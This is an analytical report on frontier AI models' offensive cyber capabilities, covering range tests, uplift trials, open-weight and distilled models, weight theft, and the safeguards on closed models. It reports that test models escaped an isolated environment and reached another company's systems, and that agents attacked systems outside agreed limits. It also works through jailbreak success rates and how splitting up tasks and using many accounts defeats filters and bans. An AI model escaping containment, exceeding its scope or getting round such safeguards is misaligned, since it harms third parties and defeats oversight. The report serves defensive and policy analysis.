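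AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI says this measure understates what models can do, because it limits how much text they can process on each task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. The shorter doubling time means that task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, rather than 2.8-fold.

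### What an attack costs

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI has not published a time for human attackers on the range. The five months that some news coverage used for comparison is how long the range took to build.

The cost of a run is small compared with what a criminal could earn. The lowest ransom demand in the 17-organisation extortion campaign was $75,000, which would pay for more than 440 runs at the median cost of $168. A gang could fail against hundreds of companies and still cover its computing bill with one ransom. It would have other costs, such as negotiating with victims and laundering the money, and real companies have staff who might interrupt the attack. Even so, the price of computing would no longer be a reason to leave small businesses alone.

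The price is also falling. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost two and a half times as much as its successor's.

### Trials with people

A range tests what a model can do alone. To measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities, AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use chatbots such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had no AI.

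The chatbots made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. AI helped most on the first questions, which suggests that it helped novices get started more than it helped them finish. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

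These results were out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) repeated the same challenges in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in less than an hour, and solving all of them cost under $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and helped only by restarting stalled work.

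The retest included no novices, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But if people almost never completed the harder attacks even with a 2025 chatbot, anyone who can install the agent should now do far better. The difference probably comes from the agent as much as from the newer models. A novice with a chatbot has to copy commands, notice errors and describe them, while an agent runs the commands and reads the errors itself. The targets were passive systems with known kinds of weakness, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include human defenders.

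A later trial found that an AI agent gave a large benefit to people who already test networks for a living or as a hobby. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair the agent. Each person had eight hours to attack a simulated network with an outer zone facing the internet and internal networks behind it. The agent was Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused such work.

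| | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the internal networks | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Average number of security findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Attacked something outside the agreed limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

Working alone, the agent scored well by finding many weaknesses in the outer zone, but it never got past it. People with AI often did, because they could redirect the agent when it was stuck. However, the highest individual score went to someone working without AI. The agent was weaker than the Astra models, and a human partner may add less as models improve.

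The last row of the table matters to attackers too. Participants with AI made 505 attempts on systems they weren't supposed to touch, compared with 8 by those without it, although four people accounted for most of them. A spy whose AI agent strays into a third party's network is more likely to be noticed, and a gang's agent could hit a target the gang wanted to avoid.

It is still unclear whether beginners or experts gain more. Novices seemed to gain more in RAND's trial. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reports that experienced teams gained most in a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box. The organisers compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. They did not assign teams at random, so those using agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. The difficulty of the task also matters, because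 experts have little room to improve on an easy challenge, while on a hard one novices may be unable to tell what the agent should try next.

### What each kind of attacker gains

AI agents give unskilled criminals abilities that used to take years to learn. Before agents, these criminals mostly ran attack programs written by others, and failed when the programs didn't fit the target. An agent can write a program to suit the target. An established ransomware gang already has people who can do this, so an agent mainly lets it attack more organisations at once.

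Building the software that directs the agents may still take some skill, and Anthropic expects this software to become a better sign of a dangerous attacker than the attacker's requests. But criminals can also download such software. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are using frameworks designed for security testers, along with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC says these tools give the typical attacker no new capability, which suggests that most criminals have so far gained speed and volume.

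Models mainly help states attack more targets, because states have too few experts and too few software flaws unknown to vendors to attack every target they want. An intelligence service whose models kept finding new flaws could spare some for less important targets that it would once have ignored, such as small suppliers and local governments.

Few terrorist groups have employed capable hackers, but a model could now do much of a hacker's work. Boko Haram's AI units, which already manage accounts and write prompts for other fighters, could in principle direct an AI agent to attack a network, and so could someone acting alone.

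Terrorists might not take up this option, because stealing a database kills nobody and makes poor propaganda. An attack on a power station or a water system might appeal more, and Cooling Tower shows that a model can sometimes get through a simulated industrial system. But real plants have mechanical safety devices and staff who can take over by hand, so an intruder who reached the controls might still cause only a shutdown. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals, and terrorists who want casualties still have simpler ways to cause them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) does warn that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. States are the most likely source of these attacks, and criminals could cause similar disruption to get a ransom.

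### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

AI can help a network's defender more than its attacker, even though the attacker needs only one way in and the defender must guard them all. Suppose a network has 20 possible ways in, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of succeeding with each. The attacker's overall chance of getting in is 33%. If a model doubles the chance of success with each, the overall chance rises to 56%. But if the defender also uses a model to find and close 15 of the 20, the overall chance falls to 18%, lower than before either side had AI.

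These figures are invented, but they illustrate the dispute. The defender comes out ahead only by both finding the weaknesses and fixing them in time. Finding them should be easier for the defender, who has a map of the network, can often read the software's source code and doesn't need to hide. Developers of the strongest models also sometimes give defenders access first.

Fixing software flaws is harder. An attacker can run an AI agent and accept the consequences, but a hospital has to check that an update won't disable its scanners before installing it. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An update can also help attackers for a while, because comparing the old and new versions of a program reveals the flaw.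 RAND's retest suggests an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack very quickly, which leaves slow organisations less time to install the update.

Defenders also have a chance to detect an attacker who has found a way in. The intruder still has to take many steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. If an intruder takes ten steps and each has a 10% chance of raising an effective alarm, the chance of completing all ten unnoticed is 35%. In March the NCSC found that models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. Zero Energy can't show whether this is still true, because nobody was trying to detect the attacks.

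Faster attacks could make detection less useful. Mandiant found that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, more than 20 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Defenders would have to respond within hours, day or night, which probably means letting software cut off suspicious computers without waiting for a person. Companies that monitor clients' networks report that AI has cut their investigations from hours to minutes, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

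Evidence that AI helps attackers has grown stronger during 2026. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but by September no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors, though none of the weaknesses involved were new. In tests, models have occasionally gone beyond known weaknesses. In July, OpenAI models escaped from what the company believed was an isolated test, exploited a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

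Defenders have also used AI successfully. AISI reported that its staff used several frontier models over two weeks to search a test copy of their own research platform, and that they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Earlier, in July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. The developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. Successful defence leaves less of a record than a break-in does, so public evidence may understate how much AI has helped defenders.

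The balance between attack and defence depends heavily on who is defending. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the scholar Rebecca Slayton, who argues that neither side has a built-in advantage and that the outcome depends on each organisation's costs and skills. A large bank can run frontier models against its own systems every night and pay engineers to fix the flaws they find. A local council with old software and two technicians may get the same list of flaws but be unable to fix them. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The council could probably reduce its exposure, since disconnecting an unused system costs little, but it doesn't have the staff to install fixes that quickly.

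## Does it matter whether the model is open, closed or stolen?

AISI tested the Astra models without their safeguards. How easily an attacker could get a model in that state depends on the route. The table shows what control remains on each route.

| Route | Filters on requests and answers | Monitoring | Bans | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the attacker may open another account | Yes |
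| Closed model on a licensed host | Depends on the licence | Mostly by the host | Mostly by the host | Yes, by ending the licence |
| Open-weight model on someone else's host | Only if the host wants them | Only by the host | Only by the host | No |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | No | No |
| Stolen weights | No | No | No | No |
| Distilled copy | Only on the original model | Only while the copying lasts | Only of the accounts that do the copying | No |

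Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training. An attacker who rents an open-weight model from a host is slightly easier to trace than one who holds the weights, because the host has payment records and can be made to hand them over.

A company can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the US Commerce Department told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. No government could force such a shutdown of a model that people have already downloaded.

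### How far behind are open models?

The newest general estimate puts the best open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. Their openness would matter little if they were years behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

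How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the date and the tests used. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some open models may therefore look better on public tests than they are. All these comparisons are with models on general release, and a closed developer may have had a better one in-house for months.

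Open models appear to lag further behind in hacking ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put it at six to seven months in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, but warned that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

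Neither estimate covers biology. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models. This finding doesn't show how good the model's answers are.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

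They used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It scores the model on each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target machine. The Last Ones is the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over in April. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

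| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was therefore better than any earlier open model and much worse than the best closed models. The one takeover in ten attempts is the most important result in the table, although the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It means that an attacker with some initial access to a small, badly defended network could leave a downloadable model to take over the network, and the attack would sometimes work.

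The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The table therefore compares the models' abilities rather than their usefulness to a criminal with an ordinary account. Such a person may find an open model that scores 32% and attempts the attack more useful than a closed model that scores 76% but refuses to help.

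The assessment has other limits. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the institutes could run, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone and is less certain than other models' scores. The Last Ones also has no defenders and doesn't penalise attackers for being easy to detect.

By December, open-weight models had made up most of the gap with that summer's closed models. AISI built new ranges with stronger security and ran K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small company network in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. There were too few attempts to tell which model is better. K3.1 Pro refused nothing,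 and each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model got through Zero Energy, which the Astra models had beaten.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Either the reduction was shallow or an attacker can break into these networks without being especially good at writing exploits. The second explanation is plausible, since real intruders can get far into a network with stolen passwords.

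AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held, while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model that can take over Zero Energy will probably appear in the first half of that year.

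When developers fix a security flaw in Firefox, which more than 200 million people use, the corrected source code becomes public before most users get the update. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, worked backwards from such fixes and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A gang could afford that, and no AI developer would be able to notice the requests.

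### Copying a model through its answers

Even if a model's weights stay secret, another developer can copy its abilities by training a model on its answers, which is called distillation. This takes a very large number of answers, and the developer will also use the model's reasoning steps if it can get them. The copy is usually worse than the original, but making it costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The copy may not refuse the requests that the original refuses, and the original's filters and monitoring don't apply to it.

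Companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model against its terms of use. On 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on such copying. It accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

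The agencies describe an organised business in which the companies spread their requests over the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers whose systems hide who is asking. They use a grey market of relays, known as "transfer stations", to get around the bans on Chinese customers. Teams of programmers share premium subscriptions bought in bulk. If a developer blocks one route, software automatically switches to another, and the companies check the quality of the answers in case a developer has started feeding them bad ones.

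China's government denies the accusation, and the Associated Press (2026) reported its rejection of the advisory the next day. Its Ministry of Commerce had already answered similar charges about Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. According to the American translators' summary, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries. Both claims could be true if Chinese companies distil only their own models or one another's, but the ministry would have had little reason to add the second if the first were a sufficient answer.

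It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The American agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and say it has made development much faster and cheaper. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason". Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.AI's model, gives a simpler explanation, that Z.AI is very good at its job and has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

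Kimi K3's performance suggests that Moonshot has skill of its own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the model went straight to first place in a public ranking of models by how well they build websites, and a model made only by copying others shouldn't outperform them. This isn't conclusive, because the agencies say the companies take the best features of several American models, and a combination might beat each of those models at some task.

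Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting the copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the strategy depends mainly on copying, better detection should make the lag grow. AISI's December results show no sign of that yet, though the companies doing the copying may have stayed ahead of the detectors.

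When a company distils a closed model, the risk of misuse depends greatly on whether it publishes the copy's weights. If it keeps the copy on its own service, the result is one more provider that sets its own rules. If it publishes the weights, everyone else gets the copied abilities too, including people the original developer had banned.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who steals the weights gets an exact copy of the model. The thief has to find where the developer stores the weights, break into those systems or bribe someone with access, move a very large file out without being detected, and then find the hardware to run the model.

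The size of a frontier model makes it harder to steal over a network. Closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Copying that much data over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six hours. If the developer limited traffic out of its most sensitive systems to ten megabits per second, the thief would have to go unnoticed for 26 days. An employee who can walk out with a disk avoids the slow transfer. According to Axios, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That case was about trade secrets in general, not a model's weights.

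Few attackers could do all this. On RAND's scale it is realistic from about level three, which includes leading crime syndicates and disgruntled employees, and much more realistic for an intelligence service. The security that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but not the few states that could mount a sophisticated operation against Anthropic in particular. Hacking agents have improved enormously since then, and thieves can use them as well as security teams, so a defence that was adequate in 2025 may not be now.

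Few attackers would want to steal a model. A ransomware gang has little reason to spend months breaking into an AI company when it can download a model that is a few months behind. Theft makes more sense for a state, particularly if the developer has not released the model to anyone. A state would also have a strong reason to keep the stolen model secret, since publishing it would give its rivals the same advantage and reveal the break-in. The theft would then give the model to one very capable user rather than to everyone, as open release does. If a thief did publish the model, everyone would have it, and the developer would have had no chance to prepare it for open release.

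### States with their own models

Controls on American models offer limited protection against China, whose companies train models nearly as good. A Chinese intelligence service can run a domestic model on its own machines, where no American company can monitor its use or close its account. Stricter filters on Claude or a ban on foreign customers wouldn't prevent this.

Even so, the Chinese hackers and police in the companies' reports kept coming back to Claude and ChatGPT, despite some risk of exposure. They presumably found the American models better or more convenient, so losing access hinders them somewhat.

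Such controls can delay general access to a dangerous capability. Anthropic tightly restricted Mythos 5 from June, and anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability from 4 November, so the restrictions delayed general access by four or five months. AISI treats this delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Four months is long enough for a software company to search its main product for flaws, but very little time for a water company whose control systems are twenty years old.

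The supply of computing power helps preserve the lead. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times a year. A country short of chips can keep up for longer if it can copy some of the results, so limits on chips and action against distillation reinforce each other.

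Controls on American models could in principle hold back Russia, Iran and North Korea much more than they would China, because none of the three has trained a frontier model, but they can download Chinese models instead. By publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot may have helped Iranian hackers more than any lapse in Anthropic's identity checks has.

### The dispute over open release

Most people who use open-weight models have ordinary reasons. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt one to a narrow task and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open software, cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with no commercial market to interest a large developer.

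Open models also keep prices down. Mozilla found in September that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a general index and cost 60% as much. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used in August had open weights.

Another argument for open models is that nobody can take them away from defenders who run them on their own machines. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost them without warning, and a security team that had built its defences on them would have lost those defences too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's escaped test models reached in July, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system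 that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told the same outlet that this is overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Zhang adds that AI tools still make too many mistakes for defenders to trust them with the most important systems. These objections apply to closed models as well, but open release has the further problem that the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

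Supporters of release answer that the marginal risk is low because attackers already have something almost as good. OpenAI tried to measure this in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and compared it with other models. According to Zhang's summary of the biological results, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The researchers concluded that release could add some new biological capability, and OpenAI released the model.

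The marginal-risk argument is sound for a model that only matches what is already available. It doesn't justify being the first to publish a model at a new level of capability, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and it doesn't account for the risk that accumulates over many releases that each add a little.

Some developers now take precautions before releasing a model's weights. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The launch still prompted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to warn that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but Epoch AI's Firefox test supports his warning. The two-week delay was also short compared with the months many organisations take to install fixes.

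Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights openly. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights over the summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far. An American ban would not bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

The worry in Congress has been different. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that build their products on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

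That is a concern about the supply chain. A model's maker might have hidden behaviour in it, or American firms might come to depend on a supplier that Beijing can influence. Governments can reasonably worry about both, but these risks fall on the model's users, whereas in misuse the user is the attacker. Barring Kimi from federal contracts might protect an agency from a flaw in Kimi, but it would not stop a gang that had downloaded the model from using it to attack the agency.

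The chairs recommend that the United States build up open models of its own. If an American developer published one as capable as K3.1 Pro, companies could stop relying on Moonshot, but attackers would have a second strong model to download.

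## Which safeguards on closed models would stop which attackers?

The developer of a closed model controls both the model's answers and users' accounts, so it can use several safeguards. If an attacker gets past one, another may still stop them.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Cost to honest users | Attacker it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Trains the model to decline harmful requests | Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous | A lone novice |
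| Screening | Runs separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers | More blocked work, slower or dearer answers | A novice who keeps trying |
| Monitoring | Looks for patterns across conversations and accounts | Less privacy | A group that hides its purpose by dividing up the work |
| Bans | Closes accounts | Loss of access after a mistake | Someone who can't easily open another account |
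| Identity-checked access | Reserves sensitive help for people it has verified | Paperwork, and exclusion of people who can't prove who they are | A criminal group that depends on anonymity |
| Limited release | Gives the model only to selected organisations | Everyone else has to wait | Almost anyone without a contact inside those organisations |
| Sharing information | Warns other companies | One company's mistake can follow a customer to the next | An attacker who switches providers |

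### Refusal and screening

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests until it also declines similar new ones. Refusal requires no information about the user, and it works well against people who ask directly. Timm and colleagues found that leading closed models turned down almost every plainly worded request for help with chemical weapons or explosives.

A program separate from the model, called a classifier, checks each request and blocks those that look dangerous. Another classifier checks the answer and can cut it off. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers also check the model's reasoning and internal activity, which may reveal a dangerous answer before the model writes it. The classifiers need to take earlier messages into account, because a user can spread a harmful request over a conversation.

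Classifiers can block harmful requests that a model's training has failed to make it refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with its classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request even with the classifiers off.

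Companies differ widely in what they block. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 hazardous biology questions, without trying to trick them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1%, apparently because the company concentrates its protections on its most capable models. The safeguards on nearly all the models had the same gap, a topic that the paper leaves unnamed for safety reasons. Most of the models answered every question about it.

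A low score may be deliberate. Of the 398 questions, 149 concern research with both medical and harmful uses. Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists ask about this research, but a developer might reasonably answer some of the questions for everyone. The scores also go out of date quickly, because companies adjust their safeguards after release. Within weeks, the share of questions refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5.

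Someone willing to try jailbreaks is harder to stop. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that, for biological weapons, a single attempt got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance each time would give an attacker about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, and about 95% in a hundred.

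Real attempts aren't independent, since a person whose first ideas fail may not have better ones. One success may also yield only part of what the attacker needs. But the arithmetic shows why screening is a good defense against novices who give up after a few refusals, and why developers have to limit the number of tries to stop more patient attackers.

### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring software groups the requests that classifiers have flagged by the account that sent them. It can also link accounts that share a payment card, device or network address. Investigators then examine the most suspicious groups and can uncover a plan that no single message would reveal. A filter that judged one message at a time could easily have missed the Chinese campaign of September 2025, in which each task looked legitimate.

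Monitoring is slower than screening, though. Anthropic needed ten days to map that campaign. Such a delay matters less when an attacker is making a biological weapon, which takes months, than when an agent can take over a network in an afternoon.

Monitoring for misuse reduces honest users' privacy, because the developer has to keep records of conversations and let staff read some of them. A law firm or a hospital may not accept this. If the developer agrees to keep no records for such customers, it loses much of its ability to notice an attacker among them.

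Banning accounts limits an attacker's attempts only if new accounts are hard to get. Suppose a developer closes each account after five attempts at the 2.9% rate. An attacker with one account has a 14% chance of getting through, but twenty accounts raise that back to 95%. Criminals can buy accounts in bulk. Customers of the Latvian network that Europol described made an average of over 1,200 accounts per SIM card, so requiring a phone number would do little to stop a gang.

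Even lone users can return after a ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second ChatGPT account. Anthropic's count of banned accounts shows that the company finds offenders, but not how many of them stopped. Bans probably work best on people who are acting on impulse or don't know where to buy another account. Security researchers whose legitimate work resembles an attack can be banned by mistake and lose an essential tool until somebody hears their appeal.

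### Do safeguards mainly burden honest researchers?

Critics object that safeguards inconvenience scientists without stopping many attackers. Biologists and security researchers ask the kind of question that triggers a filter, and they tend to obey the rules, whereas an attacker can lie or go elsewhere.

There is good evidence for the first half of that objection. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of its harmless biology questions in October 2026. These questions are harder than a biologist's usual ones, because SecureBio deliberately included many on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. Even so, a model that refuses most harmless questions isn't much use to a virologist.

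Stricter models are not always better at telling safe questions from risky ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 biology research prompts, from benign to dual-use, and found refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more prompts than earlier versions but no more of the dual-use ones, and it scored 65% lower on the paper's measure of how well refusals track risk.

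But developers can reduce this burden without giving attackers more help. By 5 November, a week after the first test, Opus 5.5 was answering 56.7% of the harmless questions and still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter about hazardous questions, its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. The objection is therefore stronger against badly tuned filters than against screening in general.

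Publishing both numbers would put pressure on companies to improve them together. On 1 December, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that if the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come top. The index still gives refusals more weight. It also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it leaves out the borderline questions that trouble researchers most.

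### Identity-checked access

Treating users differently depending on who they are answers the objection more fully. A hospital's security team and the gang attacking the hospital can send the same request, so a filter can't distinguish them by wording alone. If the developer knows who is asking, it can help the team and refuse the gang.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, is the largest example. Applicants show government identification and go through a "know your customer" check like those banks use. Approved members can use models that refuse fewer requests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI adapted GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive work and made it less likely to refuse legitimate requests. Monitoring continues after approval.

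OpenAI has also tightened security on the accounts, which would be valuable to a thief. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT but go back to ordinary access.

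Honest users have taken up the offer. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI planned to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The first organisations ranged from open-source security teams to very large companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through its communications agency's work with OpenAI.

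These numbers show that verification can work on a large scale and that defenders want it. They don't show how many attackers the checks have kept out, how many members have misused their access or how many honest applicants OpenAI has turned away. An independent researcher without an employer, or a volunteer in a country whose documents OpenAI can't check, may find it much harder to get in than a bank's security team would.

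Biology is further behind. Marshall and colleagues propose a system with three levels, in which everyone can ask ordinary questions, verified scientists can also ask about dual-use research, and the model refuses the most dangerous questions from almost everybody. They note that nobody has yet systematically deployed checks on users' institutions for this purpose. They add that such checks could fail because members might share their logins, applicants might use forged credentials, and universities differ in how closely they supervise research.

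The most serious problem is that checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intent. Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher has a real university post and would probably pass, as would the expert behind the anthrax letters of 2001. People with some training may gain more from a model than beginners do, so a system that admits trained people could admit some of the attackers a model would help most. The system would still keep a record of who asked what, which should deter attackers who hope to get away with it, but would be less likely to deter a lone attacker who expects to die.

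Identity checks are more promising against criminal groups. Gangs routinely use false names, but a convincing identity with a passport, an employer and a work history costs far more than a SIM card. It is also harder to replace, which makes bans more effective. A gang could instead bribe or hack someone who already has access, though OpenAI's passkey rule makes hacking harder.

### Limited release

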